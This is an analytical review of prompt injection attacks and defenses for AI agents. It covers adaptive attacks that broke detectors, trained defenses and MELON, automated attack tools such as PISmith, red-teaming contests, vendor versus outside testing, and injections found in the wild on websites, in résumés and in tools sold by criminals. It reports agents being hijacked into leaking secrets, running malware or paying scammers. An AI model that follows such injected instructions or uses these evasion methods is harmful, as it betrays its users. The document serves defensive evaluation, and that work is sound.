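The 12 defenses belong to four families. The simplest ones change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Successful attacks often presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task, so reminding the agent of that task does little against them.

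The second family of defenses, which includes StruQ and MetaSecAlign, trains the model on attacks. Attackers usually got past these defenses by imitating the developer's instructions. The reinforcement learning attack on StruQ worked in every case, though it only had to make the model print a set phrase.

The third family consists of detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor. The attacks that got past them tended to look like routine office notes. A detector can't flag such notes without also flagging a lot of harmless mail, especially without their context.

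The last family of defenses relies on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the key. Nasr and colleagues got past this by redefining the task instead of openly replacing it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request swapped for a request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user. The attack worked fairly well even when the attacker didn't know about MELON, because some injections happened to take effect only in the first run. An attacker who knew the design could write an injection designed to behave differently in the two runs.

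The table compares AgentDojo's standard attack with the search attack, by share of cases.

| Defense | Model it protected | Standard attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | MetaSecAlign 70B | 4% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign | (a trained model) | 2%, as its designers reported | 96% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

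The first row overstates Spotlighting's fall. In these tests, MetaSecAlign resisted the standard attack in 95% of cases without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard attack succeeded in 30% of cases without Spotlighting and 28% with it. Spotlighting therefore did very little even against the standard attack, and the low score came from the underlying model.

### Whether a broken defense is still better than none

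To judge a defense by a 90% attack success rate, we need to compare that rate with the same attack's success on the same model without the defense, which Nasr and colleagues also measured. The table shows the search attack's success rate on 80 AgentDojo cases and the share of user tasks that Gemini completed across the benchmark.

| Defense | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
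|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |

On Gemini, only PIGuard made much difference, but it also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. On GPT-5 Mini, three defenses cut the attack's success rate by about 20 percentage points or more. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses based on prompting add no robustness, but Spotlighting cut the success rate from 75% to 47%, which doesn't fit that conclusion well. The drop may be partly luck, since they report large differences between runs of the search. They also expect that a bigger search budget would raise the attack's success rates on GPT-5 Mini.

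The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a designer who tested a useless defense on that model could truthfully have reported an attack success rate of zero.

With enough effort, Nasr and colleagues broke every defense they tested that depends on a model recognizing or resisting hostile text. Their results don't extend to every kind of defense, because they left out plan-first defenses such as CaMeL, against which the attack would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the study's cases.

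### People against the search program

Contestants wrote injections on a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and learned at once whether they had succeeded. They earned more points for shorter injections. Nasr and colleagues didn't tell them which defenses, if any, were in place.

The contest and the search attack shared 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. The search attack broke 69% of them, while the contestants together broke all 29. The comparison is uneven, because hundreds of people could try a scenario, each with their own ideas, and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, about two more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People needed fewer queries, though, with the best contestant needing as few as 50.

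The contest also provides a rough measure of how much harder a defense makes an attack. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of attempts succeeded with MELON in place, compared with 11.1% without it. If that difference holds up, an attacker facing MELON needs about 28 times as many attempts per success, which gives defenders more chances to detect the attack. Contestants still broke MELON 69 times across all models.

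However, the same data makes PromptGuard look harmful. Attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. PromptGuard only blocks some attacks and lets the rest through, so it can hardly have helped the attackers. More likely, the people who attacked the defended version were more skilled or had already practiced, and something similar could have distorted the MELON result in either direction. Each defense was also tested on only one pair of user task and attacker goal.

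### What the attacker had to know

Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-resourced attacker because they wanted to know whether the defenses work, not how many resources it takes to break them. But almost anyone could afford the successful search attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which typically needed 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

Feedback is a bigger advantage. After each attempt, the search program received a record of what the agent did and, against a detector, the detector's confidence that the text was an attack. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant gets neither, but may be able to practice first. Every detector in the study except Model Armor is public, so an attacker can run a copy and send only the injections that get past it. This works less well if the company has changed the detector or put its own software around the model.

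The numbers also can't be used to rank the defenses. Nasr and colleagues used each designer's own test where they could, so the benchmarks, models and attacks differ. For example, the figure of over 80% for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, not an attack success rate.

AutoDojo gives the attacker much less information. The attacker receives only the number of times an injection worked, which a thief could find out by counting the payments that arrive. It doesn't receive the user's request or any information about which defense the agent uses. In each round, a language model takes a list of earlier injections ranked by success, proposes reasons they worked or failed, predicts what sort of defense is present, and writes a new injection. Ma and colleagues allowed six rounds.

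With GPT-4o mini as the agent, this raised the attack success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against a filter called DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. The 28% success rate against PIGuard fell to 4.6% when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are far below those Nasr and colleagues reported, presumably in part because the attacker was weaker, but the two teams also used different models and cases.

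Defenses that restrict what the agent can do resisted attacks much better than filters did. When the user's request was at its vaguest, the attack succeeded against the three filters 46–54% of the time on GPT-4o mini. An injection on such a task can look like ordinary data, which leaves a filter nothing to detect. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which limit the agent's tool calls, kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of task. CaMeL was the most secure overall but usually reduced task completion the most. Progent and ROPE reduced it by 7 percentage points or less.

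ROPE and AutoDojo share some authors, so an outside team should repeat that result. However, two of those authors also helped design PIGuard and DRIFT, and the attack worked on both, though only slightly on DRIFT.

Other designers have also attacked their own work. Chawin Sitawarin, who co-wrote StruQ, built the search attack for Nasr and colleagues. Jinyuan Jia, who co-wrote Data Sentinel, later helped build one of the strongest public attack tools. It would be hard to dismiss these results as the product of unfair tests by rivals.

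### From a published attack to a better defense

That tool, which Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, released with its code, trains a small language model to write injections. The main difficulty is that a good defense blocks nearly everything the model tries at first. The usual training method generates a group of attempts, gives each a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and compares it with the group:

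A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive A makes similar attempts more likely. If every attempt in the group fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. Against a defense that stops 999 attempts in 1,000, the model would learn nothing from about 99% of groups of ten.

When an attempt does succeed, the attacking model tends to copy it until all its attempts look alike, and it stops finding new attacks. PISmith rewards variety whenever the model's output becomes too uniform, and gives extra weight to rare successes. RL-Hammer, an earlier tool, dealt with the problem by training on an undefended model at the same time. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), PISmith's first attempt succeeded in 95% of InjecAgent cases against GPT-5-nano, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer and 11% for the usual method alone. PISmith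 still did poorly when its training started directly on frontier models, so *Climbing the Hill* trained it against a sequence of other models first.

Designers of later defenses have tested them against PISmith. *SecOPD* reports that MetaSecAlign cut the success rate of a basic adaptive attack from 99.0% to 5.5%, but PISmith still succeeded against the same model in 94.0% of cases, compared with 97.9% with no defense. A new PISmith attacker trained against SecOPD succeeded in only 9.0% of cases.

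This is the clearest example of a published attack tool doing what supporters of openness say it should. It exposed a weakness that a milder test had missed and gave designers of the next defense a much harder test to meet. *SecPO* (2026), which trains on generated injections, similarly reports that the average success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 92.6% to 9.2%, with no loss on six tests of general ability.

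These numbers call for caution because they come from the defenses' own designers, and Nasr and colleagues warned against treating any automated attack as the target to beat. A defense that survives PISmith may have learned to resist only that attack. MetaSecAlign's record is another reason for caution. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms that forced MetaSecAlign to print a chosen word every time, while the best existing method, carefully tuned, succeeded 82% of the time. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models and for another purpose. If AI can invent attacks this easily, today's published attack tools will soon be a weak test of defenses, and attackers will also have less need of them.

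A defense can be improved without a public attack. OpenAI hardened GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, which it has never released. PISmith gives people without OpenAI's resources a way to do similar hardening on a smaller scale.

### Why variety mattered more than volume

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH found that training an agent on every successful injection collected with the strongest public tool can backfire. Zorz describes their experiment, which led them to build a system called PIPETTE.

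They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The last row shows each copy's worst result.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
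| Test tasks hijacked after training | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The tool that was better at attacking produced the worse defense. The researchers think this is at least partly because both tools reuse whatever works. For example, once a tool succeeds by telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it does so on task after task. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers reported that the tool passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

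Suppose a model is vulnerable to ten attack techniques, and training on examples of a technique makes the model resist it. Training on 7,000 attacks built from three of the techniques would leave seven that still work, while training on 4,000 attacks built from six would leave four. The model would remain vulnerable in both cases, because an attacker needs only one technique that works.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) make this point more generally in *AutoPI*. Let R(c) be the share of cases in which an agent survives the best attack that uses technique c. The agent is only as robust as its lowest R(c), so a test that covers only some techniques can overestimate its robustness but never underestimate it. They cite Google's testing, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, imitating the start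 of a new conversation turn. The general attacker could also use that technique but evidently didn't use it enough.

This explains why thousands of extra copies might not help. It doesn't explain why they would do harm, and according to Zorz, both tools' collections stopped adding much variety early in training. But in another experiment that Damianakis and Psounis describe, adding training attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report that when Anthropic trained models to recognize injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user had pasted in. Perhaps a model trained on thousands of attacks of one sort learns to recognize only that sort, and becomes slightly more likely to follow instructions that look different.

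The PIPETTE comparison is small. If the two copies were equally robust, a gap of 19 to 11 or larger would still occur about one time in ten, according to a standard test that treats the two sets of results as independent. The researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the 47.5% figure doesn't measure how often attackers would hijack an agent in ordinary use. The same pattern did appear in three of their four setups, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the experiments used only a few small models, and the result may not carry over to the much larger and more varied training that the leading vendors do.

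PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking tool an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On the three models tested this way, attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 62% of its ordinary tasks before the training and 65% after, so its resistance to attacks didn't come from refusing ordinary tasks.

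*AutoPI* tests in a similar way, working through a published list of 34 techniques, writing an injection for every variant of each and revising those that fail. Against one open-weight model, it found a working injection for over 90% of the techniques, while no rival tool exceeded 65%.

This suggests that publishing a technique not yet in any public tool helps defenders much more than publishing another payload built on a known trick.

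## What outside evaluators add to vendors' own testing

*The Attacker Moves Second*, the best-known paper on breaking prompt injection defenses, came mostly from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The work is public, since anyone can read the paper and copy its methods, but it isn't independent. An independent evaluator neither sells the system under test nor answers to the company that does. The conflict of interest did no visible harm here, since Nasr and colleagues broke every defense they tried, including one of Google's. It would have mattered more if they had ranked their employers' models.

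Vendors already attack their own agents with far more computing power than most outsiders have, so outside evaluators are worth paying for mainly if they supply something else. They might find attacks that vendors missed, compare rival products, check vendors' figures, publish results that a vendor would rather hide, or test products whose makers have no red team. So far they have done best at comparing products and worst at covering small companies' products.

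### Attacks that nobody had tried

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, published tests in which new attacks raised the success rate against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. Its staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute had developed the attacks on randomly selected user tasks from AgentDojo's office suite. They measured success on other tasks to check that the attacks didn't work only on the ones used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack settings.

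CAISI also added attacker goals that AgentDojo lacked. These included running a program from an untrusted web address, sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalized phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied. When CAISI examined five goals separately, it found large differences in success rates that the average had hidden. Attacks that made the agent run a malicious program were very harmful and had a high success rate, while attempts to steal files worked less often.

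These results show that the public attacks had missed a serious weakness. Anthropic may have known about it, since a vendor can know of attacks it hasn't published, but customers who relied on the public scores would have badly underestimated the risk.

Other testers can also reuse the work. The extended code, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, comes from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, and connects AgentDojo to the UK institute's free testing software. The UK government's public collection of tests now includes Debenedetti and colleagues' AgentDojo benchmark and credits the NIST extension.

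Vendors have since become much better at finding attacks. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in far more scenarios from a public contest than human attackers did. A few government testers would now find it harder to tell OpenAI something new about its own models, though a large crowd of people with different ideas has a better chance.

### Paying strangers to attack

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute recruited such a crowd in March 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the month-long contest, in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, without knowing which company had made each one. An automated judge scored the entries, and government experts were available to decide appeals. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and got agents to break their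 rules over 62,000 times. Every model eventually failed on every type of behavior the contest targeted.

Those totals, including the 1.8 million attempts, combine indirect injections with direct attacks. In the direct attacks, the contestant played the user, for example a patient who tries to get another patient's records from a medical clerk agent. That is closer to a jailbreak than to an injection planted in an email. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap also appeared within each category of misbehavior where contestants used both methods, so easier categories alone don't explain it. The contest is strong evidence that indirect injection worked on the agents of early 2025.

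The organizers then tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that broke the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of the target behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's contests, Zou puts the share of attacks that work on other models at 15–50%. An attack on one company's model therefore often works on its rivals' models too, but the rivals benefit from the discovery only if somebody tells them about it.

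The organizers kept 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark called ART. With ten attempts per behavior, these attacks succeeded against most of the 19 models tested on nearly every behavior. Two of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, hadn't been in the contest. But Anthropic's models saturated ART, and by July 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting results on it.

Outsiders therefore have to keep collecting new attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's follow-up contest between late 2025 and August 2026.

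### Comparing rival products

Dziemian and colleagues reported on the first of those rounds, which tested 13 models on the same scenarios. The website gave the models false names that differed for each contestant, so that contestants' attention would be spread fairly among the models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants found a working attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37.

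VentureBeat found that the vendors' own reports don't use a common injection test, so a company choosing between these models could not have learned this from them.

The contest's comparison was not perfectly even, because most models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others ran with it on. Gemini did especially badly in scenarios where it operated a computer through its screen, with 16.2% of attack attempts succeeding, but it would have come last even without those scenarios.

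Outside evaluators' figures for the same model also vary from test to test. Contestants succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Opus 4.5. When Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them all on Opus, 2.5% succeeded. The Decoder reported 4.7% for a single strong attack on another Gray Swan benchmark. The contest rate includes every failed idea, while the other two tests use attacks chosen for their strength. Comparing one model's rate in one test with another model's rate in a different test therefore doesn't show which model is safer.

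Governments have compared agents too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than those built on leading US models. In some cases, the DeepSeek agents were more easily tricked into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details.

CAISI sells no models, but it is part of the US Commerce Department, and a government can favor its own country's industry. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the department's head called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". The contest gives CAISI's finding some support, since contestants broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced. But they also broke Gemini 2.5 Pro, an American model, in every scenario it faced,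 and attacks on it succeeded more often than on any other model, so country of origin isn't a good basis for choosing a model.

An independent evaluation can still make a poor comparison. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would protect three secrets in their instructions. All three models gave up all the secrets. The reported leak rate was 49% for GPT-5.4 and 20% for Gemini, but each model also wrote the attacks on itself, so GPT-5.4 may have leaked more because it is the better attacker. Ranking the models as defenders would require using the same attacker on all of them.

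### Two companies' tests of the same models

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions. Sol is the most capable, and Terra and Luna are cheaper. OpenAI tested all three for prompt injection. Anthropic also tested all three, using Gray Swan's newer benchmark. Anthropic is an outside evaluator but not a neutral one, because it competes with OpenAI and helped build that benchmark.

The table converts OpenAI's robustness scores into attack success rates. The figures for GPT-Red come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

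| Test | What the rate counts | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known attacks through connected services | Share of attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI, stronger attacks through search and other tools | Share of attacks | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI, indirect injections by GPT-Red | Share of attempts | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan's indirect injections | At least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

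Sol's results in the last two rows are closer than they look. Anthropic allowed 15 attempts, but it also reports a 3.1% success rate for a single attempt, close to OpenAI's 3.77%. Anthropic's test therefore broadly supports OpenAI's own figure for its best model. Some of that agreement may be luck, since GPT-Red revises its attacks while the benchmark's 1,130 attacks are fixed.

The two companies' results do differ for the smaller models. Luna had the lowest attack success rate of the three models against GPT-Red and the highest on Gray Swan's benchmark. The number of attempts can't easily explain this. If every attempt on Luna had an independent 2.94% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, less than the 43.9% Anthropic measured. The expected figure would be even lower if some scenarios were harder than others.

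Training against GPT-Red may have made the models better at resisting its style of attack than people's, and the effect may be stronger in a small model. A customer who saw only the GPT-Red results might choose Luna as the safest version, which would be a mistake if real attackers behave more like the contestants. The outside test pointed to this risk, which OpenAI's figures, though accurate, didn't show.

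Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards could only have helped the rivals. Anthropic also cautioned that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't comparable, because contestants had attacked that model while producing the benchmark's attacks. But Anthropic still decided which comparison to publish, so the same result would be more convincing from an evaluator with nothing to sell.

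Outsiders can't check a figure if the vendor keeps the test private. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI first scored GPT-5.5 at 0.963 against known attacks, below the previous model's 0.998. In its later report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI left the older model's score at 0.998 but changed GPT-5.5's to a perfect 1.000, which turned an apparent decline into a small improvement. OpenAI may have corrected the scoring or tested a different version of the model. The report's section on prompt injection doesn't explain the change, and outsiders can't rerun the test.

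An outside test can also be less demanding than the vendor's. In the public challenge Willison describes, an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 withstood about 6,000 attempts. In Anthropic's own tests, attackers hijacked a computer-use agent running the same model within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. If the 6,000 attempts were independent and equally good, the true success rate per attempt would probably be below 0.05%.

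The results are compatible because the tests differed. In the public challenge, the assistant had instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of something in an email. The challenge also had a single goal, while Anthropic used an automated attacker that had practiced on the company's scenarios. Willison warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. With only the public challenge to go on, customers would probably trust the model too much.

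### Publishing bad news

Outside evaluators have published many results unfavorable to vendors, even when vendors helped fund or write the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the 2025 contest, whose published results showed that every model failed. Meta staff helped write the paper by Dziemian and colleagues, which found that open-weight models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B, were generally less robust.

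Vendor involvement can still make a result harder to trust. Anthropic and OpenAI employees also co-wrote that paper, and their companies' models did best, while Google had no employees on the paper and its model did worst. This is probably a coincidence, since 464 contestants wrote the attacks and couldn't see the models' real names. But readers wouldn't have to consider whether it was a coincidence if no vendor had been involved.

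Vendors sometimes publish unflattering results about themselves too, so outsiders contribute more when a vendor publishes nothing. VentureBeat found no prompt injection results in Google's reports on its Gemini 3 models. Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favors the newer model because contestants had written some of the attacks specifically for the older one. Even so, the result that customers learned from outside researchers was mostly good news for Google.

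### Products whose makers have no red team

The contests tested models from large developers inside invented products. A small company can use the results to choose a model, but they can't show whether its own agent has too much access to customers' files.

A small company can test its agent with free software, such as CAISI's version of AgentDojo or the software from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported on. Gray Swan released the contest software without most of the attacks. But the company needs someone who can write good attacks and interpret the results, and if it has no red team, it may not employ anyone who can.

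Gray Swan has also organized a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on "production agent harnesses", the finished software that runs around a model. Reflection and other AI developers are sponsoring it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic contest of its kind. The contest comes closer to testing what customers use, but the organizers and sponsors still decide which products to include.

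An independent evaluator could probably add the most by testing popular agents from small companies, because nobody else has much reason to do it. The model's vendor is responsible only for the model, rivals gain little from the work, and the small company may not want to know about its agent's flaws. Funding for this testing is hard to find for the same reasons.

### Access, money and permission

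Outside evaluators often depend on the vendor for model access. The 2025 contest included several unreleased models, which only their makers could provide. An evaluator who wants to test the next unreleased model has a reason to stay on good terms with its vendor.

Access to a released model can also be incomplete. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because of Anthropic's protective policies. Some requests went to a less capable model under the same name, and even professional testers couldn't easily tell which one had answered. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate to the less capable model was 100%. These were tests of general ability, but the same problem would spoil a prompt injection test, because the measured attack success rate might belong to the wrong model.

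Outside evaluators can also depend on vendors for money. Gray Swan runs the leading public contests and also supplies Anthropic with Shade, so it has a reason to keep vendors happy, although its published results don't look especially favorable to them. The table compares how involved vendors were in the main tests.

| Work | Who ran it | Vendors' involvement |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tests, 2025 | US and UK government staff | None that CAISI mentions |
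| First agent contest, 2025 | Gray Swan and the UK institute | Sponsorship |
| Later contest, reported in 2026 | Gray Swan | Sponsorship, help with scenarios, co-authors |
| GPT-5.6 on Gray Swan's benchmark, 2026 | Anthropic | A rival ran the test and helped build the benchmark |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025 | Mostly vendors' staff | Employed most of the authors |

Someone who tests a product without an invitation also risks losing their account or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. The legal commitment would protect good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practices for disclosing security flaws. The technical commitment would stop companies from closing researchers' accounts for such work.

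Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that a company's own staff should not have "sole discretion" to decide which researchers had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that power at the time. A researcher who expects to publish results that embarrass a company can't rely on protection that the company can withdraw.

Companies have a reason to want some discretion, because a thief caught attacking an agent could claim to be a researcher. Prompt injection research looks especially suspicious, since it involves sending large numbers of malicious messages. But a thief is unlikely to have reported the flaw to the vendor, so an outside arbitrator could often use their records to tell a researcher from a thief.

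In 2025 Longpre and colleagues extended the proposal by calling for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programs with legal protection, and a shared way to pass each report to every company it affects. The last idea suits prompt injection well because many attacks work on several companies' models, so a researcher who reports an attack to only one vendor may leave the others exposed.

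Some companies now invite more outside testing than they did in 2024. Reflection and other developers are paying for attacks on finished agents, and in July 2026 Anthropic was setting up a similar program for Claude Opus 5. These programs give researchers permission and money, but the sponsors choose the products, the dates and the rules. The programs don't protect a researcher who wants to test an agent its maker hasn't entered.

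## Whether attackers use what researchers publish

The case for restraint depends on attackers copying published work. In 2026, several teams searched websites, résumés and GitHub for real prompt injections and found thousands. Few of these could have done serious harm, and no team traced an attack or a criminal tool to a particular paper or demonstration. This is only weak evidence that publication has done little damage so far, because the teams did not search many of the places where a serious attacker would operate, including private email.

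### Injections on public websites

In March, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Fooling AI Agents* that it had found injections on live websites. One was a scam page that advertised military glasses at a fake discount and contained hidden instructions for AI ad-screening systems to approve it. The attacker put 24 injection attempts on the page, using tricks such as zero-size letters and switching languages, and labeled them in the code as numbered layers. The attacker seems to have been working through a list, which could have come from research papers, a forum or a chatbot. Unit 42 knew of no ad-screening system that such an attack had fooled.

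Unit 42 rated injections only by the harm they would do if they worked. It put attempts to destroy data, 14.2% of its findings, in the most severe class. One was a hidden instruction for any AI reading the page to delete its database, which an agent that only reads web pages can't do. The largest group, 28.6%, was meant only to make the AI produce irrelevant output. Unit 42 gave no total, so 14.2% could be a few pages or thousands. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to stress their severity.

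In April, Google published the most direct study of whether attackers use what researchers publish. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2–3 billion web pages a month. A program looked for common injection phrases, Gemini classified each match as a real injection or an article about the subject, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI away. It found few attempts at data theft, and no significant number that used the theft prompts security researchers had published in 2025. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

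Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no counts. If the counts were small, such as a rise from 50 to 66, the increase could be chance. The archive's monthly snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. If it didn't, a later snapshot with 30% more pages could explain nearly all of the increase.

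For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They also took matching pages from two search engines that index internet-connected servers. After checking the matches, they had 15,387 injections, some with more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
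|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Stop AI from using the site's content | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine sought only the AI's own instructions, which left four that sought other secrets.

Even the large numbers in the table come from few people. The 12,075 injections from Common Crawl were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, so research published after October 2024 can't have inspired those injections.

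Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models asked to summarize the page, using four page formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). Small models given plain text did so 8% of the time, while closed models such as GPT did so 0.6% of the time across all formats. A quarter of trials in the longest format ended in an error, so some of the apparent resistance was due to errors. The test covered summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

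The search phrases came from research papers and public demonstrations, so the study was good at finding text copied from researchers. That it found only four attempts to steal secrets is some evidence that such copying was rare. But the search would have missed an attacker who learned a method from a paper and had a chatbot write new text for it.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security firm Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for an agent to make a PayPal payment. Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but thought that identical templates on many sites suggested organized tools. Shared wording is weak evidence of such tools, since the most widespread template in Khodayari and colleagues' data, found on 1,018 hosts, only told AI systems to repeat a fixed phrase forever.

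### Résumés, payment scams and tools for sale

Injections are much more common where people have something to gain. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting software company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence screening software, compared with about eight in every million pages that Khodayari and colleagues searched.

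However, over 90% of the résumé injections contained no instructions. They mostly added skills or experience in invisible text, which can also fool software that only matches keywords. If nearly a tenth contained instructions, that would still be about 1,000 per million résumés, over 100 times the rate on web pages, though the two studies detected injections differently. Most of the strategies for writing those instructions had appeared in earlier research, but applicants could easily think of telling an AI to rate them highly without reading a paper.

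In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a website disguised as documentation for programming software. The site contained hidden instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 license. The scammer had ten GitHub projects that led to similar sites. One of those sites is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two companies' findings together would double-count some activity.

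Zscaler, which also sells security products, built an agent that could browse and make payments and tested it with 26 models, using no real money and setting no spending limit. Four models paid, two versions of Llama and two of Gemini. Zscaler also tested a fake copy of DeBank, a cryptocurrency site, with hidden text that called it the official one. Two models accepted the fake in some tests, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Zscaler described these results as "measurable real-world impact", although they came from a sandbox.

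Nobody has shown that the license scam took money from an agent. SC Media reported that the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The site offered human visitors the same ways to pay, so even a matching payment wouldn't prove that an agent had made it. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, still refers to "financial losses" in its machine-written summary. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database would include a theft that the original research doesn't document.

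Criminals have also started selling injection tools to one another. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, another July report from a security company, describes tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. A calendar invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and an agent that summarizes the calendar may follow the hidden instructions.

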